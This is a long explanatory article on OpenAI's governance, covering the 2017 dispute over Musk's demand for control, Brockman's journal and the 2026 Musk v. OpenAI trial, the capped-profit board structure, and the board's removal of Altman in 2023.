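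Brockman testified that Musk said he would decide when to give up full control (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Altman similarly testified that Musk would not sign a limit on his control. Altman thought Musk wanted long-term control and would have had it under the structure Musk proposed. According to Altman, Musk offered only a vague promise that his share would shrink (Quartz, 2026).

Both men were defendants, and they were describing private conversations from nearly nine years earlier. But their testimony fits the email, which contains a prediction that Musk would lose control but nothing that would force him to give it up. If he did refuse to put a limit in writing, the missing date was not just an oversight. The OpenAI counterclaims make the charge more cautiously, saying that Musk demanded sole control "at least in the short term". Four months earlier, the company had said online that he demanded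 "absolute control", without that qualification.

Musk reportedly spoke of passing control to his children, in an exchange that Altman called "particularly hair-raising", according to Bloomberg. In the version that OpenAI published in January 2026, Musk "surprised us by talking about his children controlling AGI". Controlling a company is different from controlling AGI, and no known recording or note shows which Musk meant.

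Whatever Musk meant, the answer was close to what would have happened by default. His right to appoint four directors came with the shares from the first investment round, and he expected to own most of them. Shares normally pass to the owner's heirs, so unless the founders agreed otherwise, his children could have inherited both the shares and the right to choose four directors. In his email, Musk said the other founders could lose their seats by leaving the company voluntarily or by losing the confidence of a huge percentage of the common shareholders, but he proposed no such conditions for his own.

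### How far the fear was justified

Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure gave him "a path" to absolute control, and under the terms he had sent them a week earlier, it did. He would have started with the power to overrule all three of his co-founders. Because the board could not have grown without his consent, he could have stayed in charge without breaking the agreement.

Their prediction that Musk would choose to keep control is much less certain. His email suggests that he expected to end up with a quarter of the votes, and he may have meant it. His insistence on the fourth seat and, if Altman and Brockman are telling the truth, his refusal to be bound suggest otherwise. But Sutskever thought AGI was at least four years away, so Musk would have had to keep new directors out for years while the company looked for billions of dollars. His terms could have led to an AGI dictatorship,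 but that was far from likely.

The founders could easily have removed this possibility by agreeing that Musk's fourth seat would lapse after three years, or that a simple majority of the other directors could add new members after that date. Either clause would have left him in charge at the start, as he wanted, and would not have hurt him later if he really intended to give up control.

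## Was the principle sincere, or a move in a fight for control?

Musk's terms gave Sutskever and Brockman a good reason to refuse him, but they also had reasons unrelated to AGI. OpenAI says the talks ended because its founders would not betray the mission by giving one man absolute control. Musk says they wanted the company and its money for themselves. He already suspected this when he answered "Honest Thoughts" in 2017. In 2026 he told a jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

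Musk's terms would have given him more than half of the shares and a path to lasting control, so his co-founders had reason to refuse whether they cared about the mission or about money. Their refusal alone doesn't show which mattered more to them. Brockman's private journal is better evidence, as are the occasions when he and Sutskever had to choose between money and the principle.

### The lawsuit

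The journal became public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. At the trial, which opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, he claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and had broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donations for the purpose the donor intended. According to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026), he wanted the court to make the defendants, who included OpenAI's investor Microsoft, pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs and undo the for-profit structure.

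The law professor Sam Brunson told Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, that a donor normally can't sue a charity for changing course. A donor can get around that rule by proving that the charity lied to get the money. Musk's lawyers therefore used the journal mainly to argue that Brockman had misled Musk about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. Whether he did is a separate question from why the founders refused Musk control in September 2017. Brockman could have believed in the principle then and still misled Musk about the nonprofit two months later.

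The court did not decide whether the principle was sincere or a move in a fight for control. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the verdict form shows the jurors answered only questions about the deadline. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding about the deadline.

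Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If he won there, a court might finally decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, but it could do so without considering why the founders had turned him down in 2017.

### Brockman's journal before the talks collapsed

Brockman has kept a journal since 2010 and types in it when he has a decision to make. He told the court that he wrote it for "myself" and called its style "chain of thought", according to Cohen's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages. Brockman did not expect anyone to read them, which makes them better evidence of his motives than anything he wrote to Musk or said in court. But people who think by writing try out ideas they later reject,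 so a single line may not show what he decided.

The passage that damaged Brockman most begins, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He then asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Shortly after, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

Reports disagree about when he wrote this. Roytburg dates the passage to September 2017, while Local News Matters dates the line about $1 billion to August. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, places it days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, so probably in late September or later. Cohen describes an August entry about money and the mission and a September entry about Musk, so some reports may have combined two entries.

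If Brockman wrote the passage before 20 September, he was considering an offer from Musk that was still open. The passage looks more like a plan to get rich behind Musk's back if Brockman wrote it after promising Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. The earlier date fits the text better because Brockman was still weighing Musk's terms, and wrote that accepting them would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In the longer version quoted by 3DTested, he added that "maybe we could overrule him", an option the founders were discussing in August and early September.

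By "the economics" he presumably meant the founders' shares. In August, Zilis had noted that Brockman was fairly set on dividing them equally, according to The Verge. The September proposal would have given Brockman 11.01%, which would have been worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion. If the four founders had split their combined 84% equally, each would have had about 21%, worth $1 billion at a company value of less than $5 billion. These figures ignore later sales of shares, which would have reduced everyone's stake. But Brockman clearly minded that meeting Musk's demand for a majority would give him only about half the stake he had hoped for.

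"Our ability to choose" is more ambiguous. It could mean the founders' freedom to protect the mission or just to run things as they liked. The "glorious leader" question is ambiguous too. People usually use the phrase mockingly, about dictators, so it suggests that one-man rule bothered Brockman. But Brockman was asking whether he would pick Musk, and he might have been happier with somebody else. In "Honest Thoughts", he and Sutskever objected to anyone holding that position.

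In that email they also told Musk how much they wanted to work with him, which seems less frank in light of Brockman's journal. If Brockman had already written about a chance to "get out from Elon", he left a good deal out of an email in which they asked everyone to be honest. He may have wanted both to work with Musk and to get away from him, since Musk was their main source of money as well as the obstacle.

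In January 2026, OpenAI answered some of Musk's quotations from the journal but, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, not the lines about the "glorious leader" and the $1 billion. Brockman had to explain those on the stand in May. According to AIChief, he said he had been trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life, and that $1 billion was an outcome that would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. His explanation is believable, but in giving it he conceded that he wanted to be very rich.

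Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then pointed out that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion and that he had put in no money for it. Molo asked whether he had given back the extra $29 billion, and Brockman admitted that he had not. The exchange was embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of his motives in 2017, because he received that stake under a later structure. It also doesn't show that he did better by refusing Musk, since 11% of a successful company run by Musk might have been worth just as much.

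### The entry of 6 November

By November, Musk had withdrawn his offer and was trying to persuade the others to merge OpenAI into Tesla. On 6 November Brockman wrote the entry that Musk's lawyers relied on most. OpenAI published long extracts from it in January 2026, arguing that Musk had taken lines out of context.

The extracts begin with notes of a conversation among Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Altman wanted Musk to stay on the board and hoped to avoid a "war". Sutskever slightly preferred a public benefit corporation, or B-corp, but said he could be happy with the nonprofit. He and Brockman had breakfast together, and Brockman recorded their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp".

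Brockman then considered what they could tell Musk, writing that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers cited this passage in January 2026 when she refused to dismiss the case before trial. In the part of her order reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), she wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". She had to decide only whether the dispute should go to trial, so she did not need to find this reading correct.

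The text around Brockman's remark about lying suggests that he was trying to avoid making a promise he might break. He went on to write that they should instead say they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. The order of events also supports this reading. Cohen reports that Brockman wrote the entry partly before and partly after a meeting with Musk, and in OpenAI's extracts the remark comes before his account of the meeting.

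Roytburg, by contrast, says Brockman wrote the line after a meeting at which he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which would make the line close to a confession. Brockman testified that he never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*. But according to the judge's order, both he and Altman gave assurances about the nonprofit in late 2017 and early 2018. Brockman and the judge may disagree about what counts as a commitment. OpenAI uses "commitment" for the terms Musk asked for in October, which Brockman and Sutskever never accepted.

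The context does less for what Brockman wrote next:

> the true answer is that we want him out.

Brockman couldn't see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit company "without a very nasty fight". He also expected that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about wanting to do it without him. OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever rejected Musk's terms because they thought it would be deceptive to accept them and later create a company without his approval. That explains the line about lying but not the word "correctly", which means that Brockman expected Musk's complaint to be true.

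OpenAI also says they wanted Musk out because they did not want to become part of Tesla, thought he would start a competitor there whatever they did, and expected his departure to end the deadlock over absolute control. The entry supports some of this. Brockman ranked their options, and his first choice was a B-corp with an "appropriate control structure", ahead of a well-funded nonprofit and of quitting to start something new. So he was thinking about the control structure even when writing only for himself. But he didn't say what would make it appropriate, and in the same entry he wrote that "we have this great position of power" and could quickly lose it.

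The meeting went well. Musk told them that nobody would give a nonprofit $10 billion and he had not expected to supply 70% of its cash. But he encouraged them to try and offered to reduce his title if that would attract donors. Brockman was delighted at the prospect of outperforming Musk "even at something he's great at". He then wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that converting it to a B-corp without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

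Molo's side treated this as an admission. Brockman testified that he had been considering whether to force Musk off the board. OpenAI acknowledges that its founders discussed this privately, and according to the entry, Sutskever felt that "we morally should not be kicking elon out". They left Musk on the board until he chose to resign in February 2018. Brockman's explanation fits what happened, but it doesn't cover everything he wrote, because he also condemned converting the nonprofit without Musk. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, a year after Musk left.

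Brockman was still thinking about money after the talks with Musk ended. A few days after the meeting, he wrote under the heading "our plan" that it "would be nice to be making the billions", according to Roytburg.

### When they had to choose

Sutskever and Brockman faced their clearest choice between money and the principle on 19 September 2017, when they were ready to commit to Musk's plan. They admitted the next day that they had at first chosen money. If they had cared about the principle above everything else, they would not have come so close to signing.

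But they turned down Musk's offer with no other investor waiting. If they had mainly wanted to get rich, accepting it would have been the obvious way to do so. They may have hoped for a better deal without him, as the journal suggests, but that was a large gamble in September 2017, when Musk was supplying most of OpenAI's cash and could stop at any time.

Zilis also recorded their objection to one-person control in August, before the talks failed, so they did not invent it afterwards to justify the break. It could still have been a bargaining position, because they were arguing about shares in the same conversation. In November 2015, however, OpenAI was going to be a charity and the founders had no shares to divide. Even then, the day before a dinner with Musk, Sutskever texted Brockman his worry that "since he'll be bankrolling it it'll be hard to stop it", according to a collection of the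 trial exhibits on Hugging Face. The message isn't specifically about AGI, but it shows that Sutskever was uneasy about Musk's influence almost two years before they fought over the company.

In "Honest Thoughts", these two offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire, which they would hardly have done if they were trying to take the company for themselves. But the offer was fairly safe, because Musk would have had to accept limits on his own power in return, and he rejected the email within minutes. A message that Zilis sent to Musk's money manager in August 2017 is better evidence about Brockman. She listed the leadership of the new company as an open question and noted that "Greg 100% doesn't want to run it", according to The Verge. He wanted shares and a say in the company, but not the top job.

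Brockman wrote on 6 November, about the proposed merger with Tesla, that they would have preferred the B-corp, "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla". They preferred to stay independent of Musk even though a nonprofit could give them no shares and Tesla could probably have paid them well in stock.

This is strong evidence that they did not refuse Musk just for the money. It is weaker evidence that they were not trying to keep control of their own laboratory, because staying out of Tesla served both that aim and the principle. The "position of power" that Brockman mentioned was theirs, and no document from 2017 shows them proposing to share it with anyone outside the group.

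Musk's motives were mixed too. OpenAI says he told the others that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars, and that he needed and deserved a majority of the shares. He also wanted control to keep the project "from going squirrely", as Zilis put it to Musk's money manager. He may well have believed he needed the shares for humanity's sake. Brockman, Sutskever and Musk each argued for the arrangement that suited him and connected it to the good of the world, so it is hard to judge their sincerity from what they wrote.

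### Altman's testimony and his own ambition

On 12 May 2026 Altman told the jury that the principle went back to OpenAI's founding, which was the broadest version of the company's case. He also testified that Musk was a bad fit for OpenAI, Ruwitch reported.

The three boards he proposed in 2015 are consistent with this, because none of them would have let one person decide alone. They show that he was willing to share power, but because he gave himself a seat on each, they don't show whether he would have gone without it.

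By 2017 Altman wanted to be chief executive, as Musk did, and he seems to have dropped his earlier view that the laboratory's manager should stay off its board. Sutskever's September 2017 proposal would have given Altman a board seat, and there is no sign that he offered to give it up in exchange for the job. In his reply to "Honest Thoughts", Altman praised the nonprofit but didn't say why he wanted the title.

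Zilis's note to Musk of 22 September suggests one practical reason for the praise. Altman had told her that the move towards a for-profit company annoyed Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Karnofsky might give more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

Altman seems to have cared less than Brockman about owning shares. In August 2018 he wrote to Musk that he would probably take none in OpenAI's new for-profit arm, because he wanted to be "completely unconflicted" and wasn't doing it for the money, though he might want some if OpenAI ended up building something valuable other than AGI. According to Bloomberg, he confirmed in court that he has only an indirect interest, through Y Combinator. His lack of shares is some evidence against greed. But a chief executive can have a great deal of power without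 owning any of the company, so it doesn't settle whether he opposed Musk's control partly because he wanted the position himself.

### What mixed motives imply

Sutskever and Brockman probably did believe that no one should have absolute control of AGI. They had said so before the talks failed, and they turned down a large stake in the company. They also wanted money and didn't want to work under Musk, and for several weeks they put money ahead of the principle. The case for Altman's sincerity is weaker, because defending the principle also kept his rival out of the job he wanted.

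None of this shows the principle is wrong. A majority owner who can block new directors is dangerous for the same reasons whether the people who point it out are selfless or hoping to become billionaires. Even if Musk's lawyers proved everything they alleged about Brockman's greed, the board rules Musk proposed on 13 September would still have let him keep control for as long as he liked.

Brockman and Altman had reasons to exaggerate Musk's ambitions in 2017 and stronger ones in 2026, when he was asking a court to remove them. So their claims about what he said in private, such as his remark about his children, need more caution than the seat numbers in his own email.

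Their motives also bear on what they would do after Musk left. Opposing one-person control was much easier for them when that person was Musk than it would be if it were one of them. Sutskever and Brockman had nearly given up the principle in exchange for shares, so they needed rules that would bind them too.

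## What checks on one person's power did OpenAI build between 2018 and 2023?

After Musk resigned from the nonprofit's board in February 2018, the people who had opposed him were free to write rules for themselves. They published the Charter that April and set up a for-profit company in March 2019. The nonprofit's board had authority over the company and its chief executive, and investors had no right to seats on the board.

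### The Charter

The Charter is OpenAI's statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. Altman sent Musk a draft on 2 April 2018, and Musk replied "Sounds fine", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In the published text, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power".

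The Charter's promise to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" is broader than the 2017 principle, because it also covers power held by a small group, a company or a government. If a government wanted OpenAI's help in crushing its opponents, staff could point to the Charter and refuse. But the promise covers only how people use the technology, not who runs OpenAI, for how long, or who can remove them. A chief executive with absolute control could have made the same promise. OpenAI also didn't define "unduly" or name anyone to judge which uses met that description.

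Another promise in the Charter could make control more concentrated. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The founders wanted to avoid a race that left no time for safety work. But merging the leading projects would leave fewer independent ones and give more power to whoever ran the combined project.

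OpenAI must still publish the Charter under a 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, although BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* described five principles that Altman shared in April 2026 as the Charter's replacement.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI still needed money for computers. Musk had cut his funding, and its rivals belonged to companies that ran their own cloud computing businesses, as Fortune (2019) noted. OpenAI says it received only about $130 million of the $1 billion that donors pledged in 2015, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

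Zilis told Musk that by March 2018 Altman was considering an investment with a return capped at 50 times the original sum. A year later, OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Employees could also earn a capped return. OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds, but The Economist reported that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. If those increases compounded, the cap would double in about four years.

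The cap limited how much money investors and employees could make, but it did not limit anyone's power over AGI. It also made control of the nonprofit more valuable, because the nonprofit would own most of the wealth if AGI succeeded on the scale OpenAI hoped for.

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners contribute money or work in return for a share of the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. The limited partners signed documents accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. In October 2022 Altman told Musk that the structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

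The board could also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. This mattered to Microsoft, the largest investor, because its licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology. A majority of the small board could therefore have ended Microsoft's claim to OpenAI's later inventions.

OpenAI added two rules on conflicts of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. The rules addressed a problem Sutskever and Brockman had admitted to in 2017, that the prospect of valuable shares had stopped them from asking about control.

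### The power to dismiss the chief executive

The nonprofit's bylaws of January 2016, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), let the board remove any officer "with or without cause". The president or any two directors could call a special meeting with 48 hours' notice. More than half of the directors had to attend, and a majority of those present could decide. Without a meeting, the board could act only if every director consented in writing.

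Removing a director was easier. The directors were also the nonprofit's only members, and a majority of the members could elect or remove a director by signing a written consent, with no meeting or advance notice. OpenAI probably amended these bylaws later, since they allowed at most seven directors and the board had eight by 2019. But a simple majority could still dismiss the chief executive until 2025, according to David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) summarised his analysis.

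Nobody outside the board could vote a director in or out. State attorneys general supervise charities, but they don't normally choose who runs them. The directors could also change the bylaws. These rules did not provide the "ironclad" guarantee against one-person control that Sutskever and Brockman had wanted in August 2017. The 2016 bylaws even allowed a board with a single director, who would have had absolute control.

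### Altman gets the job

Altman told Musk in an email on 6 March 2019 that "We made Greg chairman and me CEO of the new entity." He didn't say who had made the decision or why. Eighteen months earlier, Sutskever and Brockman had told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted the CEO title so much. No published document shows that he gave them an answer that satisfied them.

They may have thought that the title mattered less now. TechCrunch quoted someone at OpenAI as writing that Sutskever and Brockman led research and technology, "with Sam helping out on other aspects of management". Altman's role was larger than this suggests, because he was also raising the money. In the same email to Musk, he mentioned discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment.

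Altman took no direct stake in the company. *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reports that he originally did this to keep a majority of the board independent. With eight directors, at most three could hold stakes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have filled all three places, leaving none for any other director who had invested.

Without shares, Altman also had no shareholder votes to protect him. His mentor Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator, gave two explanations for why Altman would work on something that wouldn't make him richer. One was that he probably had enough money already, and the other was that "he likes power".

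### What Altman said about his own power

Altman discussed these limits at a Bloomberg conference in June 2023. When the interviewer asked why people should trust him, he replied, "You shouldn't", according to Fast Company's *Sam Altman*. He said no one person should be trusted and pointed out that he had no shares with extra votes: "The board can fire me. I think that's important." He also thought the board should become more democratic over time, until it included "all of humanity", according to Analytics India Magazine.

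He was right about the formal position. But his job depended on the directors he was describing, and he had a vote on who joined them. OpenAI had not set up a way for the public to choose any of the directors.

Four months earlier, on 18 February 2023, Altman had made a similar claim in a private text to Musk, who had been attacking OpenAI in public. Altman called Musk his hero and said the attacks hurt. He wrote that OpenAI had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to "unilateral control over AGI", and that he believed they both thought this was critical. The exchange appears in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026).

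The phrase is close to the "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" that Sutskever and Brockman had warned Musk about in 2017. But Altman seems to have meant that OpenAI had become strong enough to stop Google from developing AGI alone. Such competition can keep one company from dominating the others without limiting any one person's power within a company. Altman was also trying to calm Musk down, so the text is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's internal checks worked.

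### How the design compared with the 2017 principle

The structure solved the problem with Musk's terms because nobody could buy or inherit a majority of the board. According to The American Bazaar, Altman testified in 2026 that he had offered Musk a chance to invest in 2019, and that Musk declined because he no longer invested in startups he didn't control.

Altman had one vote out of eight, and any five directors could dismiss him. On paper, this was a much stronger check than Sutskever and Brockman had hoped for in August 2017, when they wanted some way to overrule the leader if everyone else disagreed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used the structure as a selling point. On 10 November 2023 he asked an audience which they would trust more, a nonprofit or a company "entirely controlled by one human being", meaning Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

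But dismissal is a drastic remedy, and the directors had to be willing to use it. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had relied on Altman as a counterbalance to Musk. Now Altman was in charge, and no one had comparable influence to oppose him. Brockman chaired the board that supervised Altman, but he also worked under him as chief technology officer. Sutskever, the chief scientist, was likewise both a director and Altman's subordinate. The other directors were more independent, but they were not at OpenAI every day, and several had demanding jobs elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo, for instance, ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

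### From nine directors to six

In March 2019 the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and five outsiders. Four were D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The fifth is uncertain because OpenAI's announcement now lists Zilis, but Altman's draft and TechCrunch's report listed Sue Yoon. Zilis was a director by 2020, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*.

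Two more outsiders joined the board in 2021: Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman and CIA officer, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Karnofsky left that autumn because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis all left in 2023. Hoffman had co-founded another AI company the year before, and Hurd briefly ran for president, Newsday reported. The board had not replaced any of the three by November.

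The table shows how this changed the votes needed to dismiss Altman, assuming that every director voted.

| Date | Directors | OpenAI employees | Outsiders | Votes needed to dismiss Altman | Could the outsiders do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Yes, if unanimous |
| End of 2021 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Yes, with one vote to spare |
| November 2023 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | No |

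By November 2023 D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner needed a fourth vote, from either Brockman or Sutskever, to act against Altman. Appointing a new director also took four votes, so the outsiders and the employees could each block the other side's candidates. This weakened the check on Altman, and it could have happened without anyone planning it. People who know enough about AI to supervise a laboratory often have ties to its competitors, so a board that takes conflicts of interest seriously will keep losing such directors.

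Six people were also very few to supervise OpenAI, which had a reported value of $80 billion according to BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. They were supposed to represent humanity, but the public had no part in choosing them.

### The people outside the board

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by June 2023 and reportedly owned 49% of the company, but it had no board seat. This is normal when a nonprofit owns a business, because a seat for investors would look like a conflict of interest, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. Microsoft could not tell OpenAI what to do, as Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

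Microsoft still had informal power over OpenAI. In December 2018, Altman began arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. By 2023, OpenAI relied on Microsoft's machines and expected to need more of its money. The directors could legally ignore Microsoft's wishes, but its computing and money would have been hard to replace.

Employees had a different kind of leverage because they could quit. They had agreed that the mission came before their shares, but that didn't require them to stay. They and the outside investors owned the company that the nonprofit controlled, according to a chart of its structure that Fortune (2023) reviewed. OpenAI's reported value rose from $27 billion in June 2023 to $80 billion in November, so a board decision that damaged the company could cost employees a lot of money.

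OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave, although Sutskever and Brockman had argued in 2017 that such a threat would lose its force as the company neared AGI. By November 2023 OpenAI had about 700 employees, and if most of them left together, they would take much of the company's value with them. A rich competitor could hire them and continue the work outside the nonprofit's control. The leverage of the staff and Microsoft would help the board remove a chief executive they had lost confidence in, but it could also keep him in his job if they preferred him to the board.

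## What happened when the board removed Altman in 2023?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, using a power it had held over him since 2019. He returned to the job within five days. Four of the six directors acted together to remove him: the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, and Sutskever, whose vote the other three needed.

### Sutskever's memo

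Sutskever explained his part in the removal under oath, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025 and in court on 11 May 2026. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but would not call it planning, because it had not seemed feasible. He had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left in quick succession.

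After those departures, the outside directors no longer had enough votes to dismiss Altman by themselves. But Sutskever evidently thought that some of the directors who left would have protected Altman, and he could supply the vote that the three remaining outsiders lacked.

Sutskever took his concerns to those three, and after some discussion one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the right response was "Termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman heard about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman,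 with whom he had signed "Honest Thoughts" six years earlier.

If Sutskever was right about Altman, the board could investigate its chief executive only in secret. But the secrecy also meant that nobody could correct the memo's mistakes, and Sutskever had checked very little of it. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo included a claim about why Altman had left Y Combinator. Murati said she had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also did not check with Brockman before repeating something Murati had told him about Brockman's departure from Stripe. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him.

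Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of these people, but he never discussed with them whether they would. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He also said he had learned no facts that changed his view.

Sutskever stood by the main charge in court, testifying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had good financial reasons to go easy on Altman, since his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion by then and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he now runs a competing laboratory, Safe Superintelligence.

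### The directors' reasons

Toner told the court by video that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that she described "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight. In a longer extract in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she also cited what two members of his management team had told the board and "his manipulation of board processes".

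Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said in a May 2024 interview that the directors had learned about it on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated under oath that the news reached the board through social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*). Zilis is close to Musk and Toner isn't, but both say the board wasn't told about the launch beforehand.

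McCauley gave the fullest list. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a part of her deposition in which a lawyer put six incidents to her and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.
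- He did not disclose that OpenAI had released a test of GPT-4 in India without the review of a joint safety board.
- He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He misrepresented the legal department as having told him that a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the safety board's review.

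The wording is the lawyer's. McCauley was less definite about the first item than the others, saying only that the failure to add a safety expert had "exacerbated our concerns".

Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This is probably the most serious charge, because it concerns a safety check and comes from the person he spoke to. But McCauley relied on screenshots and Sutskever on what Murati told him, so all three accounts may go back to her. Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review in the end, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

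Several of the complaints that did not depend on Murati were about who sat on the board. According to Toner's deposition, which Heath also quotes, Altman emailed the directors in April 2023 saying D'Angelo should step down over a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold a product that used other firms' language models. The directors had already agreed that a conflict became unacceptable when someone was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, and Quora wasn't doing that. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman offered a different reason for removing D'Angelo. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director.

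She also said that Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock over new directors. The board had considered four AI safety researchers, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds. Will Hurd had left the board to run for president, and Altman, who expected him to return, wanted to give his campaign several hundred thousand dollars. Altman dropped the idea when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

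D'Angelo and Toner also learned by chance that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. Other investors had asked D'Angelo at a dinner how the fund worked, and he emailed the board to find out. Altman had been sitting on the board as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever both held shares, so if the fund counted as an interest too, three of the six directors had one by November 2023, which broke the board's rule that only a minority could.

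Toner and McCauley lost their seats in the fight with Altman, and they gave this evidence in a lawsuit whose plaintiff wanted him removed. But they describe specific emails and conversations, many of which other people witnessed. McCauley summarized the problem by saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as quoted by The Mendocino Voice (2026).

### From dismissal to return

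On 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The 2016 bylaws let a majority remove directors by written consent, which may be how the four acted without Altman or Brockman finding out.

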